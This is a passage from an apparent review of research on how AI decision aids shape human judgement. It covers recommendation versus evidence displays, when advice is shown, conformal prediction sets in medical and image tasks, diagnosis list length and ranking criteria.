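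Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and by results. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance after it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). Six experiments compared aids that went no further than analysing information with aids that selected an action. In these, tau was 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after it broke down.

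The last figure concerns breakdowns, so it supports status displays less strongly than it appears to. Someone who takes over from a system that has stopped faces a different problem from someone who receives wrong advice and doesn't know it. Onnasch and colleagues counted the acceptance of wrong advice separately, under situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). The correlation there was only −0.29, from 11 experiments.

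The individual correlations show that the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues contribute to neither the breakdown figure nor the one for situation awareness. They enter the analysis mainly as evidence that automation helps while it works. The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments on either side of the line, both by the Berlin group, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis provides good evidence that recommendations help when they are right, but the main evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong descriptions still comes from the original 77 participants.

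Most of these participants were students in simulations, and real control rooms and hospital wards are more complex. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can be used to predict performance in complex work. They think simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so researchers should base design principles on observations of complex work.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) also does not show that leaving out the explicit recommendation protects people, because every version it tested included the AI's answer. Experienced tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI, which gave a label alone, a label with written reasons, or a label with the relevant passages highlighted. Wrong labels misled people in all three forms. With the label alone, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and online participants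 in about 76%. Written reasons increased overreliance, and highlighting made little difference. Arguing for the AI's answer may therefore do more harm than pointing to the evidence.

A small medical experiment seems to point the other way. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills had 11 doctors and 10 medical students judge forearm fractures in children with two simulated aids. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and explained its reasons. The other gave feedback on the user's own diagnoses. The researchers suggest that only the novices relied too much on the second, less automated aid, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to use it well.

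The idea that novices need more guidance is plausible, but the data barely support it. None of the study's hypotheses held up, and the difference between doctors and students on the cases where the aid was wrong could easily be chance (*p* = 0.211). Each person saw only four cases with each aid, and the aid was wrong on just one of them. If the note to the published table is right that positive scores favour the less automated aid, the students did better with that aid on the wrong cases, because their score there is positive.

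### Evidence for and against each option

The aid that gave feedback on the user's own diagnoses follows a proposal called evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller set out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative system need not recommend an answer and then justify it, as explainable systems usually do. It may remove unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, and can also ask for a comparison, such as what supports one diagnosis over another. Users decide which options to explore and in what order, and Miller expects them to rely on the evidence rather than a recommendation.

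Such a system needs a way to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supports an option. One method is the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(evidence | option is true) / P(evidence | option is false) ]

A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. Suppose, in an invented example, that an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other skin lesions. The ratio is 4, so the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. A second feature appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a weight of about −0.69. If the two features are independent within each group, their weights add up to about 0.69, so together they double the odds of melanoma. The screen could show the weights as a longer bar in favour of melanoma and a shorter one against.

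The weights leave out how common the disease is. If 10% of such lesions are melanomas, the odds start at 1 to 9. Evidence that doubles those odds makes them 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The evidence on the screen favours melanoma, but the lesion is still probably something else. A doctor who only compares the bars will overestimate the risk, so the display also needs to show how common the disease is.

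*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this method to images, showing evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments comparing the method with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation without a recommendation. People who saw evidence for and against each option decided more accurately and relied less on wrong output than those who received recommendations, but they also rejected slightly more good output. They concentrated more on the displayed evidence than on their own knowledge, which could be a weakness when the model has missed something the user knows.

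*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) had less encouraging results. It added a group with no AI and a group given both a recommendation and the evidence. The system hid the evidence until participants asked for it. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants looked at little of the evidence. An evaluative display depends on users being willing to investigate, and people short of time or interest may not be.

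In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people used either a recommending or an evaluative design. The two groups performed equally well, but recommendations led people to require less evidence, which changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used, explains how accuracy can hide such a change. The theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence that person needs before saying "yes". Suppose half the patients in a screening task are ill. One doctor detects 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of 80%. A second doctor has the same ability but accepts weaker evidence, detecting 87% of the ill patients and wrongly flagging 30% of the healthy ones. The second doctor's accuracy is about 79%,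 but false alarms are now more than twice as common as missed cases. Whether the second doctor's results are worse depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a related approach with professional pilots. They studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilot must choose another airport. Pilots prepare for this throughout a flight by keeping track of nearby airports. A system that recommends an airport only in an emergency doesn't help them prepare. It also encourages them to reason backwards, from the recommended airport to reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

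The researchers built four versions of an assistant and tested them with 32 pilots. The recommending version appeared in an emergency, sorted the airports and marked up to three as suitable. The continuous version also ran during normal flight and highlighted in yellow or red anything that might limit an airport's use, such as a wet runway, but it made no recommendations. A third version showed continuous highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The fourth had no AI.

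Pilots given continuous support thought more about matters the system didn't cover, and they accepted this support more readily than recommendations alone. They decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. These results mostly concern how pilots reasoned and how quickly they decided, not whether they chose well. The findings suggest that designers can offer both evidence and advice. A pilot who has been following the state of nearby airports for an hour has some basis for judging a recommendation when it arrives.

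Zhang and colleagues also describe two medical systems that help with earlier parts of a decision. One, by Lindvall and colleagues, directs pathologists to regions of a tissue sample that might contain a tumour, without showing the model's confidence or whether it classifies each region as tumour. The designers set the threshold low so that the system would miss very little. If none of the suggested regions contains a tumour, the pathologist can be fairly sure that the rest of the sample doesn't either. The other, a proposed redesign of a sepsis tool, would suggest laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about a patient instead of only issuing a risk score.

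The pathology system shows that evidence displays can also produce automation bias. The pathologist examines the marked regions independently but trusts the system about the unmarked ones. A tumour in an unmarked region would therefore lead to an omission error, even though the system makes no recommendation.

### Advice at once, after a first answer, or only on disagreement

A designer who wants to keep the recommendation can still change when it appears. One technique, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can use the advice. The system may ask for the user's own answer first, impose a wait, or show advice only on request. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, groups cognitive forcing with evaluative AI because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

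Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs on choices about nutrition. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's explanation immediately. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the published results combine the designs, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Users also tend to dislike being slowed down, according to Zhang and colleagues' account of this research, and they get no help from the AI while forming their first answer.

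Committing to an answer first can also make people dismiss good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Confidence in the first answer may be part of the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers to reasoning puzzles differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, so someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level would have about a 37% chance at the next level up. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were correct, so the pattern wasn't only due to confident people being right more often. But the researchers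 looked for it after the experiment, and everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the data can't show that committing to an answer made people less willing to switch.

Kokje and colleagues compared several timings for the advice in three experiments. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. A real face-recognition model supplied the advice and was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

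In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of their 160 pairs and could request it by pressing a key for the other half. They requested it for about 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. Participants did slightly better with always-visible advice when the model was right. They did somewhat better with advice on request when the model was wrong, although this difference was not statistically significant.

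People were most likely to follow advice they had asked for. They seem to have asked when they couldn't decide, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake. When they didn't ask, they avoided the model's errors but also missed its help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the model's verdict, but for half the pairs it showed a score for how similar the faces were only if participants asked. They asked for the score on only 12.6% of those pairs, and when they did, they followed the verdict less often than when the score was visible from the start. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people asked for advice when they were undecided but asked for the score when they doubted the verdict. Their doubt was partly justified, since they requested the score for 19.9% of the wrong verdicts and 12.0% of the right ones. But when the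 verdict was right, those who asked did worse than those who hadn't, because seeing the score didn't overcome their doubt.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with advice shown immediately, and 40 by answering first. When participants answered first, the system showed the model's verdict only if it differed from theirs, and they could then change their answer. They did so in 43.6% of the disagreements.

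Readers can use the published shares of each kind of decision to calculate accuracy separately for pairs the model got right and pairs it got wrong.

| Decisions | Right when the AI was right (*r*) | Right when the AI was wrong (*s*) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Final answers, advice at once | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Final answers, advice only on disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

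Advice improved accuracy by four to five points with either timing. The difference between the timings was not significant overall, and the higher score was barely above the 92.5% the model achieved alone. Surprisingly, the more selective display helped people use the model's correct verdicts but left them worse off when it was wrong, the opposite of what a designer would want from it.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. The first experiment supports this fairly well. In the third, overreliance fell only if we count just the decisions in which the advice appeared. Participants with the selective display accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, against 2.12% for those who saw the advice at once. But in another 1.92%, their first answer already matched the model's wrong verdict, so the system showed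 no advice. Including these brings the total to 2.82%, which is higher than with advice at once. Underreliance fell rather than rose, as participants rejected correct advice in 4.01% of decisions with the selective display and 5.58% with advice at once.

The researchers also found that people agreed with correct advice less often when it appeared only after they had made a different decision. Some of this difference comes from how the comparison is set up, because everyone shown advice this way has already decided against it, while advice shown at once also accompanies the easy pairs.

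Participants using the selective display did worse when the model was wrong. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that the participant and the model shared, which never trigger any advice. This seems to be only part of the explanation. The model was wrong in 258 of the decisions made with this display. In 66 of them, participants had already made the same mistake on their own, and people who saw the advice at once would presumably have got many of those pairs wrong too. In another 31, participants had been right but gave way when the system contradicted them. That makes 97 errors, compared with 73 when the advice appeared at once. Advice that appears only when it disagrees may be hard to resist. However, the model's errors involved just nine pairs of faces, so a few unusual pairs could have had a large effect.

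Participants knew that the selective display would show advice only when the model disagreed with them, so a blank screen meant that it agreed. If a participant and the model make the same mistake, the blank screen falsely confirms the participant's answer.

Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, and immediate advice where speed matters more. They add that when a model is far more accurate than its users, the bigger worry is that they will reject good advice. These suggestions conflict for passport control, which is high-risk and uses very accurate software. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so border officers who see the same system every day may treat it differently.

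Face matching is an awkward test for selective advice because it has only two possible answers, so a person and a model that are both wrong always agree. In medical diagnosis, a doctor and a model can both be wrong and still disagree. The system would then show its advice and prompt the doctor to look again, but that advice would also be wrong.

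## One recommendation, several options or options to avoid

Face matching has only two possible answers, but a doctor choosing a diagnosis or treatment may have a dozen options. A decision aid can show one of them, several of them, or the ones it rates worst. What the aid shows can also have legal consequences, because the US Food and Drug Administration has treated medical software that gives a single output differently from software that gives a list.

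### The case for each display

A set of options is more likely than a single recommendation to include the right answer, as in the four-diagnosis example. It also makes the user choose instead of just accepting one answer. Designers hope that choosing will keep people thinking, which is also the aim of cognitive forcing.

A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list of options and gives the user one definite claim to disagree with. A doctor surprised by it has a reason to look at the patient again. When the screen shows three options, one will often resemble the doctor's own plan and may seem to confirm it.

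A system that only lists options to avoid leaves the user to decide what to do. Its warnings are meant to make a doctor reconsider when leaning towards a plan marked as dangerous, so they don't help if the doctor was never going to choose that plan.

The value of a set depends on whether users can recognise the right answer in it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert who always picks the right answer if the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. The table applies these two users to the four-diagnosis example and adds an invented doctor who recognises the right answer half the time and otherwise guesses.

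| Options shown | Set contains the right diagnosis | Expert is right | Guesser is right | Doctor who recognises it half the time is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| A, B | 87% | 87% | 44% | 65% |
| A, B, C | 96% | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 100% | 25% | 63% |

The expert does better with each added option, the guesser does best with a single recommendation, and the doctor in between does best with two options. Adding C as a third option makes the set slightly more likely to contain the answer, but it also gives the doctor another way to guess wrong. Real users probably fall between the extremes too, and only experiments can show where.

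### The sepsis experiment

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues compared all three displays. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

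The advice came from a model trained on the records of 21,065 intensive-care patients. For each new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases and sorts them into twelve treatment plans, which combine four fluid decisions (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, which remove fluid) with three vasopressor decisions (none, one or several). The estimated risk of each plan is the share of similar patients on that plan who died in hospital. This averages only about eight patients per plan, so some of the estimates must be rough.

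The researchers first checked the model against the records of 6,928 other patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors had said they most wanted help with complex cases, so the researchers used such cases to test how people handle imperfect advice.

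The experiment included 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Each read descriptions of four to six real patients and, for each patient, chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice. One group saw the plan with the lowest estimated risk, another saw two or three low-risk plans to consider, and a third saw one to three high-risk plans to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis specialists, who never saw the advice, had already scored each plan from 1 to 7. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest score for that patient.

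| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians with a recommended treatment did better than those with options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, *p* = 0.002), the only statistically significant difference in the middle column. Their lead over physicians with options to consider (*p* = 0.14) and over unaided physicians (*p* = 0.077) could be due to chance, so no display was shown to be better than no advice. The researchers had originally planned to analyse the full 1-to-7 scores instead of the share of optimal decisions. In that analysis, the same difference was the only significant one, and only barely (*p* = 0.049).

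Even so, physicians who saw the recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. It was optimal in about a third of decisions, which is roughly what we would expect if it was good in two of the six cases. Anyone who always followed it would have done much worse than a physician with no aid.

Physicians overcame poor recommendations largely by adjusting them. Sivaraman and colleagues classed a plan as neighbouring if, on the treatment grid, it matched the recommended plan for either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away for the other. Physicians who saw a good recommendation chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%), while those who saw a poor one chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%). The increase was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring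 plans were also much more likely than distant ones to be optimal.

In the case of a woman with a kidney infection, for example, physicians were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan when they saw the recommendation. Under this plan, vasopressor treatment depends on the response to fluid. The model could not have recommended it because its grid contained no conditional treatments. The researchers think surprising advice made physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards the advice. Consistent with this, physicians with a recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

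This explanation is plausible, but the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, and it depends on where the best plans were. Moving partway towards poor advice helps only when the best plan is close to that advice, as it usually was in these few cases. If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, physicians would have moved away from it. Physicians also followed the recommendation exactly in 26.8% of decisions, whereas 8.0% of unaided decisions happened to match it. This increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good.

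The result seems to conflict with the aircraft-icing and air-defence experiments, which suggested that explicit recommendations do the most harm when they are wrong. Physicians rarely chose the recommended plan on their own (8.0%), so it must often have looked odd to them, which may help explain the difference. They might be less likely to question a wrong recommendation that looks ordinary.

Physicians shown options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice. When the options were poor, the share still rose, from 1.8% to 17.8%. A few physicians disliked being shown conflicting plans. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

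Warning physicians about options to avoid had little room to help when the warnings were sound, because physicians seldom chose those plans even without warnings (5.2% of decisions, compared with 5.0% with them). When the system warned against a good plan, the share of decisions in favour of the plans it listed to avoid fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians in this group commented that knowing what not to do was less helpful than knowing what to do.

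The number of options may not be the only reason the displays performed differently. The single recommendation stated its risk in words, as a "low risk of mortality" compared with other treatments. The researchers explain how they selected the options for the two lists, but don't mention ordering them or showing figures beside them. Four physicians in the options-to-consider group asked for more precise numerical predictions, so they probably saw no exact ones. A list with the lowest-risk plan clearly at the top might have worked more like a recommendation.

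The physicians were also reading case descriptions, took a median of 106 seconds per decision, and mostly worked at academic hospitals. The researchers chose complex cases, so the results may not apply to routine patients, for whom the model's advice is better and guidelines already settle many decisions. Expert scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a patient would have survived. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation first and letting doctors open other options if they want, but did not test that design.

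### How a prediction set is built

In the sepsis experiment, the designers limited the list to two or three options. A prediction set can vary in length from case to case, because a rule selects the options so that the set contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that assigns a score to each option, even if the scores are not calibrated.

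The designers start with a group of calibration cases for which they know the right answer. For each one, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A low score means the model did well. Suppose nine cases give these scores, from lowest to highest:

0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.62, 0.88

The next step is to find a threshold. If *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the acceptable error rate, the threshold is the score at this position in the list:

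position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

For 80% coverage, *α* is 0.20, so the position is 10 × 0.80 = 8. The eighth score is 0.62.

The system then scores every option in the new case and keeps those scoring 0.62 or less, which are the options with a probability of at least 0.38. In the four-diagnosis example, the doctor sees A (0.46) and B (0.41), but not C (0.09) or D (0.04).

The rule treats the new patient as a tenth case. If nothing sets this patient apart from the other nine, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks from lowest to highest. In the lowest eight ranks, it is no higher than the eighth calibration score, so the set includes the true diagnosis.

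Changing the coverage changes the threshold. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.88, so options need a probability of at least 0.12 and the set is still A and B. For 70%, the threshold is 0.52, so options need at least 0.48. None of the four qualifies, and the set is empty. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, point out that an empty set doesn't contain the answer, so the system can let the user choose from all the options. For coverage above 90%, nine calibration cases are too few to set a threshold, and the system would have to show every option.

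With this simple score, the model can be uncertain even when the set is short. At 80% coverage, a patient with probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 would also get an empty set, although the model is very uncertain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate score that accounts for the combined probability of all higher-ranked options. This score tends to produce longer sets when the model is uncertain, and a penalty stops them from growing too long.

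The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. The assumption fails if, for example, a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient or replaces its scanner. The system may then include the right diagnosis less often than guaranteed, and users will see no sign of this on the screen.

Coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose 90% of patients have common conditions, and their sets contain the right diagnosis 85% of the time. If the sets for the other 10% contain it only 35% of the time, overall coverage is still 80%. A doctor who sees a patient with a rare condition would be wrong to assume an 80% chance that the diagnosis is in the set. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may also fail among cases with large sets, which are often the hardest cases.

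The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases that could have been drawn. With only nine cases, an unlucky set can make the threshold much too strict. About one time in ten, coverage intended to be 80% would be below 63%. Cresswell and colleagues used between 1,180 and 5,000 calibration cases for each task, which makes a shortfall that large very unlikely.

### Experiments with prediction sets

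A prediction set is unordered, so it does not show which of its members the model gives a higher probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes several ways people might use one, including forming a judgement first and checking whether the set contains it, or using the set to narrow their choice.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the prediction set. In their study, 2,751 people made 194,407 judgements about images. The strict version of the system required participants to choose from the set, while the lenient version encouraged this but allowed other labels. Participants were more accurate with the strict version.

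The strict version can do better even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the set lacks the right answer. If a set contains the right answer 95% of the time, choosing an answer outside it can help in only the other 5% of cases, and people may not know which cases those are. Each time they go outside a set that does contain the right answer, they get the case wrong.

The strict version can still lead someone who would have been right alone to a wrong answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and gives a method for keeping its frequency below a chosen limit. Using human judgements from two studies, the paper found a trade-off between accuracy and such harm. The trade-off makes a strict display hard to defend in medicine, because a doctor who has good evidence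 for a diagnosis the display leaves out needs some way to choose it.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether a set of suggested answers works better when its length varies than when it is fixed. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set, which varied in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the correct answer about equally often, and did not show the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants could choose any answer.

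People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three fixed options on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. They also did better than people without help. People with the fixed options did better than people without help on two tasks, but not significantly better on the object task. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The prediction sets were shorter than the fixed lists of three, averaging between 1.68 and 2.49 options, which probably explains part of their advantage. The researchers repeated the emotion task with a less efficient rule that produced longer sets. Accuracy was 59.1% when sets averaged 2.49 options and 56.9% when they averaged 2.77, compared with 55.4% for the fixed lists. People did best with sets of only one option, and the less efficient rule produced fewer of them.

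In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, prediction sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single recommendation, which complicates the case for showing several options. The sets may help mainly because they give one answer when the model's confidence is high and several only when it is low. The experiment had no group that always saw one recommendation, so it does not show whether varying the number works better than always giving one.

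On the emotion task, the model's top answer was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people using prediction sets. The sets contained the right answer in about 92% of cases, so participants picked it at most about 64% of the time when it was there. They were closer to the half-expert in the earlier table than to the perfect expert. The model alone also beat assisted people on the Wikipedia task, but not on the object task. Hiding the model's first choice made it harder for people to benefit when the model was better than they were.

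The wording on the screen was also misleading. In the emotion task, it gave a 92% probability that the answer was one of the options shown, but 92% was the average coverage and stayed the same whether the set had one option or several. Participants still chose from the prediction sets about as often as the stated coverage. They also learned the correct answer after every choice. This quick feedback, which doctors seldom get, would have helped participants judge how far to trust the sets.

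### Diagnosis lists

Doctors often begin with a differential diagnosis, a short list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, studied how an AI's list changes the one a doctor writes. They randomly assigned 22 physicians at one Japanese hospital to read 16 case descriptions with or without ten diagnoses suggested by an AI. The physicians had two minutes per case to list up to three diagnoses, most likely first. The AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in 8 of the 16 cases.

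Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2% were also on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who didn't see it. The 15-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the list's influence. The rest of the overlap would probably have occurred anyway, since the AI listed ten diagnoses for each case.

The list had less effect on the physicians' first choice than on their second and third. It raised the share of first choices that matched it by about 10 percentage points, and the shares of second and third choices by about 18 and 19 points. Physicians may have been surer of their first diagnosis and used the list to fill the remaining spaces. Using it this way could remind them of a condition they had forgotten, but it could also lead them to investigate an unlikely one.

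When the AI's list of ten diagnoses did not include the correct one, 56% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list still matched something on it. The share was again about 15 percentage points lower among physicians without the list, so the list seems to have influenced physicians' diagnoses even when every option on it was wrong. Offering ten options did not prevent this.

The effect on senior physicians was smaller and not statistically significant. Most residents and senior physicians said they wrote their own list before checking the AI's, while most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case. Writing their own list first may have helped the senior physicians resist poor suggestions, but they also had more knowledge. Harada and colleagues chose the overlap measure after the trial ended, and it measures where the diagnoses came from, not whether they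 were correct.

### How long a list should be

Longer lists look better when researchers count only how often they include the right answer. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles about software that produces diagnosis lists. On average, the lists contained the correct diagnosis 70% of the time, but this varied widely between studies. The lists also varied in length, so a program could raise its score just by naming more diseases.

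The programs did not find the right diagnosis more often than clinicians did, but clinicians' own lists improved slightly when they could revise them after consulting a program. The review also raised the concern that long lists of low relevance can leave doctors more uncertain than before. It covers software available before the middle of 2015, so the 70% is weak evidence about current models, but the problem of choosing from a long list remains. Harada and colleagues note that doctors usually pursue about three diagnoses at a time, so someone given 20 may discard the right one, particularly if it is far down the list.

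There is better evidence about small numbers of treatment options. Altinger, Maher and colleagues asked 402 American doctors whether to keep a patient's current plan or switch to an alternative (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, 2025). One case involved referral for hip surgery and the other an opioid prescription for back pain. The alternatives were all common anti-inflammatory painkillers with similar benefits and risks. No AI was involved.

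Doctors chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw only one and in 62.1% when they saw two or more. In an influential older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, a second alternative instead made doctors more likely to stay with the existing plan, apparently because choosing between the two alternatives was difficult. Another team later failed to reproduce that result.

Altinger and colleagues varied the number of alternatives further in the opioid case. The share of doctors who switched was 30.5% with one alternative, 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. If doctors had picked at random from everything on the screen, the share would have kept rising as the list grew. The groups with two, three and four alternatives each had fewer than 70 doctors, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference between them.

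These results suggest that two alternatives may be enough to move doctors away from a habit. They do not show that two alternatives lead to better decisions, because the researchers designed the cases so that both staying and switching were reasonable. If an AI offered two bad alternatives, the same effect could produce more commission errors.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models mathematically how many products a system should show a customer. A longer list is more likely to include a product the customer will like, but it takes more effort to search. In the model, this effort grows with the logarithm of the number of products, so going from two to four adds as much effort as going from eight to sixteen. When the customer has given only some of their preferences, the system may need to show more products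 to cover the remaining possibilities.

Dong and colleagues assume that customers always pick the best product on the list. That is a fair approximation for headphones, since customers decide what suits them. But a doctor often can't tell which diagnosis on a list is right without further tests, so a calculation based on shoppers would tend to make medical lists too long.

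## Putting the options in rank order

A screen that shows several options has to put one of them first, even if the designer intends no ranking. In a ranked list, the order follows a criterion the designer chooses, such as how likely each diagnosis is or how urgently it needs treatment. The system scores every option on that criterion and lists the highest-scoring one first. People tend to concentrate on the top entry, so the choice of criterion can change what they decide.

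### Choosing a criterion

In the four-diagnosis example, sorting by probability gives A, B, C, D. But a doctor may care more about the damage a missed disease would do. Suppose missing A, B, C and D would cause 2, 10, 3 and 50 units of harm respectively. Multiplying each figure by the probability of that diagnosis gives the expected harm of ignoring it. The last two columns add an invented cost of testing for each disease.

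| Diagnosis | Probability | Harm if missed | Probability × harm | Cost of test | Expected harm ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.41 | 10 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.04 | 50 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |

Sorting the options by expected harm gives the order B, D, A, C. D rises from last place to second, although the model still gives it a probability of only 4%.

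Ranking by expected harm divided by the cost of the test returns the order to A, B, C, D. Sorting by probability gives the same order, so a doctor who saw only the list could not tell which criterion produced it.

Ranking by harm requires someone to judge how bad it would be to miss each disease, for example that missing D is 25 times as bad as missing A. No model can learn this from patient records. The ranking also gives a lot of weight to small probabilities. If the true probability of D were 9%, its expected harm would be 4.5 and it would move to the top of the list. Small probabilities are often the least reliable estimates, because models usually have few examples of rare diseases to learn from.

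### Learning to rank

Some programs learn to rank from past cases. *Design, implementation, and evaluation of the computer-aided clinical decision support system* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2023) describes a Japanese program that takes a patient's symptoms and test results and returns a ranked list of possible diseases. Designers can train such a program in three ways. The pointwise method scores one disease at a time, the pairwise method learns which of two diseases should rank higher, and the listwise method, which Miyachi and colleagues chose, evaluates the order of the whole list.

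They measured the quality of that order with a standard score called normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each relevant disease adds credit, divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position. A disease in second place therefore adds 63% of what it would in first place, and a disease in tenth place adds 29%. A perfect order scores 1. In tests on about 26,000 cases from the medical literature, the listwise program scored 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a pointwise version trained on the same data.

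In one hard case from a published report, the patient had fever, headache, a sore throat and clouded consciousness, among other symptoms. The program ranked acute HIV infection, the confirmed diagnosis, first with a score of 1.61, and sepsis ninth with a score of 0.13. It orders diseases by how well they fit the symptoms. A list sorted by urgency would probably have put sepsis much higher.

### What ranks leave out

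A ranked list doesn't show how far apart the options are, so a reader can't tell from the order that A and B are nearly tied. On the Japanese program's list, the second diagnosis, polyneuropathy (a disease of the nerves), scores 0.10 below the first, while the third, viral meningitis, scores 0.60 below the second.

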